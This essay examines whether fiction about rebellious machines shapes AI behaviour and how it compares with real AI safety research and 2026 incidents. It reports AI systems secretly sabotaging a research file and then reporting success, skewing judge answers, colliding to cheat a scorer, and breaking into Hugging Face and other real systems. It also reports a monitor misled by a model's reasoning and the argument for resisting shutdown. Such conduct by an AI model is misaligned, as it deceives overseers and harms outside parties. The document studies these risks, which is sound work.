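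Tice and colleagues separately tested old stories rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. These worked much less well than documents about specific high-stakes decisions. One possible reason is that most of the words in a story go to scenery, plot and other characters. Another is that a small model may be unable to apply the example of a loyal friend to a decision about its own replacement. Anthropic had more success with stories, but it used more capable models and wrote many of the stories to explain a character's reasoning.

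Anthropic's remedy doesn't prove that stories about hostile AI caused the bad behavior either, because teaching a model ethics could improve its behavior whatever the cause.

*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, by a critic of AI companies, makes this objection and offers two other explanations that fit the same results. "Hyperstition" here is the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about. The model may instead have learned from stories about human blackmailers and behaved like an employee who is about to be fired. The emails would have encouraged this, because an affair mentioned early in a story usually matters later. Alternatively, training by reward may have given the model a weak tendency to seek power. In either case, training on many good stories could have suppressed the behaviour.

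A reader replied that the good stories do provide evidence, because they show that what a model learns before post-training can affect whether it blackmails anybody. This makes Anthropic's explanation plausible, but it is better evidence for the influence of pretraining in general than for the influence of stories about evil robots. The same reader thought that role-playing and the contrived plot were probably also important.

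Later research strengthened the case that stories about human characters can change how AI systems behave. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving and receiving advice, none of which featured an AI. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for help insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which a user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in about 1 per cent of the conversations with insults.

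In another experiment, researchers trained an assistant on stories in which helpful characters responded to a certain cue by talking about bees and dismissive characters responded by talking about crows. They also swapped the two subjects to make the comparison fair. The assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit about 50 per cent of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10 per cent. If fictional machines influence models in the same way, HAL, who is polite and useful before he starts killing the crew, may be a worse influence than the Terminator. Nobody has tested this, and the researchers trained finished models on specially written stories, which is quite different from pretraining on a century of novels and films.

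The critic in *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* worries that the theory pressures people to stop writing about the dangers of AI. The critic argues that if stories did make an AI hostile, the company that chose to train on them would be responsible, not novelists who did not know anyone would use their work this way. A reader who defended Anthropic's research agreed that AI companies would be responsible for filtering their data. The results of Tice and colleagues also give writers little reason to censor themselves, since companies can improve a model more by adding good examples than by removing bad ones.

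The critic also objects that a very capable AI wouldn't need a story to get the idea of seeking power. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, and an AI that planned well could work this out for itself. If so, removing every story about evil robots from the pretraining data would not make such an AI safe, though removing them might still affect how today's models behave when it is unclear what they should do.

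### How long does the influence last?

Text that a model learns from before post-training may influence its behavior only weakly. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They trained a model on documents about clerks who follow a charter that shares out work fairly, whatever a crew charges. Then they gave it 8,192 practice examples in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples fit both following the charter and minimizing cost.

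When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the practice examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that put cost before the charter. The rate fell to 13 per cent. In conversation, the model explained and endorsed the charter just as readily as before.

This weakens the hope that good stories alone will keep an AI well behaved, but it also suggests that a small amount of suitable training might overcome the influence of bad stories, at least in situations similar to those the training covers. Baines and colleagues also cite work at OpenAI, which found that the effects of such documents tend to disappear when developers train a model to reason. Anthropic found that its improvements lasted through further training, so it remains unclear whether such effects last. When Tice and colleagues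 later trained their models on harmful medical, financial or sporting advice, even the model pretrained on good examples became broadly misaligned.

### Failures that don't look like HAL

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer misbehaves in the original tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this progress but describe other failures in simulations with newer models from several companies. They deliberately searched for bad behaviour, so their figures don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

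In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a research project it had objected to. The project would remove a model's internal representations of its own states, and Gemini believed this would stop the model from saying that it withdrew consent. Gemini secretly replaced a crucial file with zeros, which made the experiment useless, then let it run and reported success. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times secretly.

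In another test, several Claude models had to judge whether a different AI had followed its instructions. The AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct answer was no. When told that this answer would help train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 86 per cent of the time. When told instead that the wrong answer would discourage refusals, it gave that answer 17 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped a dishonest company founder hide a $35,000 payment from investors in some runs, but in others it refused or warned the investors.

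GPT-5.5 was helping a user who asked for something wrong, so its part in the fraud can be explained without stories about hostile AI. Gemini and Claude disobeyed people to protect other models or behaviour they thought was right, not because they were playing an evil machine that wanted to survive. Their behaviour is closer to what happens in stories that are sympathetic to the machines. A century of fiction contains so many kinds of robot that almost anything an AI does will resemble one of them, so a resemblance is weak evidence that science fiction influenced the AI.

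## How well do the stories match the risks that researchers describe?

Many AI safety researchers fear the outcome shown in robot rebellion stories, that people will lose control of machines, but they don't expect the machines to hate anybody. They expect trouble from machines that pursue goals people didn't specify carefully enough, and that seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. The stories differ most from the risks researchers describe in the machine's feelings, its body and its defeat by a hero. They are closer when they show machines acting together and people failing to switch them off.

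### Wishes that come true literally

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the argument about goals in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960. He defended Samuel Butler's fear of machine rule against people who thought that nothing could come out of a machine that its makers hadn't put in. His counterexample was a checkers program that changed its strategy by studying past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener concluded that such a machine had already escaped its maker's complete control.

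Wiener then turned to tales of magic rather than stories about robots. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to carry water, and it nearly drowns him because he can't stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. In both tales, the magic does exactly what was asked, regardless of what the person forgot to mention. Wiener's industrial version is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. It could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

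He also imagined a machine that learns when to launch nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to teach it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might achieve "a nominal victory on points" but lose everything else, including the country. The film *WarGames* featured a similar machine 23 years later.

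Wiener advised making sure that the purpose of any machine people can't interrupt is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". A machine with the wrong purpose can be dangerous without any malice. Speed increases the danger, since a fast machine may finish before anybody understands what it is doing.

Wiener did compare machines to slaves, though not to angry ones. Owners want a slave to be both clever and obedient, he wrote, but "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He suspected that clever Greek slaves in Rome had often managed their duller masters. His later book *God & Golem, Inc.*, which The Marginalian (2019) quotes, warns readers not to expect "a comfortable hammock" where robot slaves will wait on them. Domin promises humanity something very like that hammock in *R.U.R.*

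### Why power helps with almost any goal

Wiener explained how a machine might do the wrong thing, but not why it might resist correction. Later researchers added the argument, known as instrumental convergence, that very different goals call for many of the same intermediate steps.

Suppose a hospital tells a capable AI to shorten its waiting lists. More money, computing power and access to records would all help. The AI can't shorten the lists if somebody switches it off, and it will stop trying to if somebody gives it a different goal. An AI whose only goal is to shorten waiting lists therefore has a reason to gather resources and avoid correction, even if it doesn't fear death or have any opinion of human beings. The same reasoning applies if the goal is to prove theorems or sell shoes.

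This argument shows that power would be useful to an AI, but not that an AI will seize it. Seizing power may not be worth the trouble for a small task. The AI may also have been trained to accept correction, or it may expect people to catch it. The argument applies most strongly to a system that plans far ahead and pursues results without limit, and current systems may not be like that. Judging how well the argument describes real AI requires evidence, and until 2026 much of that evidence came from staged situations such as the blackmail tests.

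### Hatred and the wish for freedom

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' motives with help from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

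A summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, describes how the trouble started. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but one agent decided that it couldn't solve its task legitimately and set up a message board, which about 1,200 agents eventually used to help one another cheat. Within hours they had a way to cheat on all the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail any agent that had obviously cheated, so they tried to find out how the scorer worked and to make their cheating look honest. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined.

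The investigators analysed the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick it or tamper with it. Some agents joined to get the answers to particular tasks or access to shared computers and accounts. They were trying to get a good mark, and none of their reasons was a grievance, a wish for freedom or a wish to become the masters, as the Robots do in *R.U.R.* Collecting other people's access rights to pass a test is also a small, real example of power being useful for an unrelated goal.

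Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during similar exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic blames recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could do harm, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on.

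Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, it more readily acknowledged that it might do harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence left no doubt that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond its task.

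Motives are hard to establish from what a model writes. In July, Anthropic said that Claude seemed to attack real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September, the company regretted having relied so heavily on the model's own account of its beliefs. METR's findings require the same caution, and they rest almost entirely on one week of activity, although the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own computers lasted longer. An agent with a secret grievance might never write it down, but no such grievance is needed to explain why agents taking a test tried to cheat on it.

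Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is a fair word for the OpenAI incident if it means behaviour far beyond what the company intended. He didn't mean that the model had developed malicious goals. Some simulations come closer to a revolt. In one, Gemini sabotaged research it had objected to, so the incidents don't rule out defiance in other circumstances.

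### A body

None of these systems had or needed a body, because they attacked only computers. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, published in December 2018, draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts. It gives several reasons why storytellers prefer machines in human form. People think of themselves as the most intelligent beings and so imagine other intelligent beings as human. Fictional machines usually do work that people used to do. And films need actors, whose feelings an audience can recognise.

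A robot body gives the hero a physical enemy to fight, but it also makes the danger seem to depend on progress in robotics. Fictional AIs often have no such body. HAL is part of a spaceship, Colossus is a sealed computer and the Entity is only software. These three give viewers a better picture of the 2026 incidents than the Terminator does.

### A sudden and united revolt

Čapek's Robots rise up all over the world, following instructions in a leaflet. Researchers disagree about whether a real loss of control would be as abrupt. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a very capable AI overwhelms humanity quickly, from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover. Butler's machines, which become the masters without an uprising, are closer to the accumulative kind.

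In the OpenAI incident, more than 50 agents posted on the message board within a few hours of the first message. But agents had been using unsanctioned boards during training since May, according to an OpenAI presentation that Greenblatt cites, so people had about two months in which they could have treated this as a warning.

The agents' cooperation is the part of the incident that most resembles *R.U.R.* Some agents agreed to end their own attempts early to gather information for what they called the "collective", unlike Skynet, which acts above all to survive. But hundreds of agents that used the board stayed out of the attack on Hugging Face, and one refused because it recognised the activity as malicious. Most of the attackers were copies of one model facing the same kind of test, which may explain their cooperation without any loyalty to machines in general. In Anthropic's incidents,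 each copy of Claude worked alone.

### The off switch

In the films, people usually fail to turn the machine off because it defends the switch. Wiener worried about a less dramatic problem, that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

The Claude incidents fit his worry well. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight, but the models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time without anyone stopping them. One incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it only in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 records of Claude's work, had not included the relevant ones. It later widened the search to about 481 million records and found no further incidents as serious.

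Anthropic has since built monitors that check a model's reasoning for sabotage or recklessness. When it tested them on the old incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to also classify its surroundings as simulated. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably.

In the January incident, the model tried to abandon its task but found no way to do so, so it carried on and broke into other organisations' systems. HAL, by contrast, kills to avoid being disconnected.

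People can still switch these systems off once they know they have a reason to. OpenAI says it deactivated the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* examined how Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using AI agents inside their own companies. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small operations outside their developers' control, but couldn't protect them well against a determined effort to shut them down. It made this assessment several months before the July attack, and a more capable model might be harder to stop.

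### Human courage

John Connor and Ethan Hunt beat the machines through nerve, loyalty and good timing. In *R.U.R.*, several of the directors face the siege bravely and die anyway. Researchers who are optimistic about AI don't base their optimism on heroes either.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic, and compared the reasoning on each side. Among others, they examined Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, two computer scientists with opposite views. LeCun expects developers to improve AI gradually and to find a countermeasure for each new danger. For example, he expects everybody's personal AI assistant to block manipulative messages from other AIs, much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy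 compares permanent control of a superintelligent AI to a perpetual motion machine. He thinks the software would have to stay free of errors for a century or more, and that humanity would get no second chance after a fatal error.

LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do today. According to Koçak and colleagues, they disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast can't represent the whole field, but it shows an uncertainty about recovery that films conceal by always giving the hero another chance in the last ten minutes.

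The remedies that came out of the 2026 incidents were also mundane and unlikely to become the plot of a film. Anthropic believes that properly cutting the test environments off from the internet would have prevented all four of its incidents.

### Do the stories distract from present harms?

Some critics think the rebellion stories do damage even when nobody believes them, because they draw attention away from harm that AI already causes. The Royal Society's report warned that "false fears may misdirect public debate". It said that implausible robots could overshadow biased decisions, the loss of privacy and unreliable digital infrastructure, which are harder to turn into a gripping story. It also noted that many news outlets in Britain illustrate articles about AI safety with pictures of the Terminator.

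Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, argues that film-makers start with the drama rather than the technology. A plot needs an enemy, a victim or a hero, so writers give the AI whatever abilities the part requires. She thinks people who take the result literally overlook how companies and governments use real systems to score, nudge, exploit and watch people. She prefers to treat the machines as metaphors. On one reading she cites, HAL stands for organisations that blame human error and can't admit their own flaws.

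In *Strong and weak AI narratives*, Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024) extend the complaint to non-fiction. They call a narrative "strong" if it gives AI human or superhuman powers and "weak" if it deals with the limited systems that already exist. They fear that strong narratives will crowd out discussion of bias, fake images and copyright, and will influence where governments direct money and attention.

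The policy examples that Bory and colleagues give are more reassuring than their conclusion. Politicians use grand language in speeches and introductions, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates specific uses such as biometric identification, education and border control. Similarly, a 2017 European Parliament resolution opened with Frankenstein's monster but went on to address legal liability. Bory and colleagues also classed every existing AI system as narrow, which was debatable in 2024 and is hard to maintain about agents that organise a break-in together over several days.

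The Royal Society's 2018 report said that many popular stories were about things decades or even centuries away. That is still true of humanoid robots that rebel, but no longer of AI agents that break into a company against their developer's wishes. The report also concedes that extreme fear can be useful. Some of its workshop participants thought that frightening images of nuclear power had encouraged the industry to take safety seriously.

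The complaint about distraction extends beyond films. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial which said that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and asked for discussion of actual risks. One researcher interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the wonderful stories in books about superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

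### Testing the distraction claim

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present problems. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that they differed in content but not in style.

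Participants then rated different outcomes. The table shows how the ratings of people who read the catastrophe headlines differed from the control group's. A dash means the experiment didn't include that measure.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
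| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happens | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the catastrophe headlines had distracted people, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen. Only the impact rating in the second experiment did (−0.42). That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of tests they ran, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. After the same correction, only three differences in the table were significant: the two for existential harm and the +0.18 for immediate harm in the first experiment. In every group in the third experiment, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

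This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction claim, that people have a fixed amount of worry and that fears of doom use it up. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that the result is more convincing because Hoes herself dismisses the existential scenarios as "sci-fi doom", so she had no obvious wish to defend them.

But the experiments don't test everything that the critics fear. Participants answered right after reading five headlines once, so the results don't show the effect of watching a film, or of growing up with dozens. Participants could also rate every harm as highly as they liked, but front pages have limited space and parliaments have limited time. A minister might worry equally about two problems and still have time to deal with only one. Bory and colleagues are mainly concerned with this competition for attention, and Hoes and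 Gilardi's experiments can't show whether it happens.

Campaigners who want the public to act on AI have a practical reason to discuss nearer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern than extinction does. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see themselves in a story about the end of humanity. If they are right, an extinction story is more likely to lose the public's attention than to draw it away from other problems.

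### What a story can prove

In a 2007 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term "generalization from fictional evidence" for the mistake of treating invented events as observations. Somebody who says that AI will turn on humanity because Skynet did is making this mistake. James Cameron made his fictional defence computer start a war because he needed one for the story. A forecaster can give one outcome a 10 per cent chance and another 30 per cent, but a storyteller has to pick one and show it happening. Each detail that a writer adds to make a scene more convincing also makes that exact scene less likely to occur.

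The mistake is easy to spot when someone cites a film as proof, but people who would never do that can make it too. They may assume that a dangerous AI will announce itself or have a central computer that somebody can blow up. They may also look for signs of resentment and feel safe when an assistant is polite.

Some people make the opposite mistake and decide that something won't happen because it sounds like a film, but a story about AI is equally poor evidence for that conclusion. This was part of the reason the Budapest students put the danger a century or two away, and part of the reason some disarmament groups avoided the issue of autonomous weapons.

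Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, offers a more academic version of this dismissal, arguing that the belief in AI as an existential risk has its origins in fiction. That may well be true of many people who hold the belief, but an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is correct. A better test is whether an argument remains without the story. Wiener's argument doesn't depend on the enchanted broom, because he also has the examples of the bottle factory and the programmer who lost at checkers, whereas someone who fears AI only because of *The Terminator* has no argument apart from the film.

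The Hugging Face incident shows that a story's plausibility is a poor guide to what can happen. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that if somebody had posted the events as a story on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in AI risk, readers would have dismissed it as "too on the nose". They would have found the humans too blind and the AIs too close to what theorists had imagined.

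Mowshowitz also considers the incident a close match for what people had predicted, though such a match is easier to claim in hindsight. One of METR's investigators described it as a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay in Planned Obsolescence.
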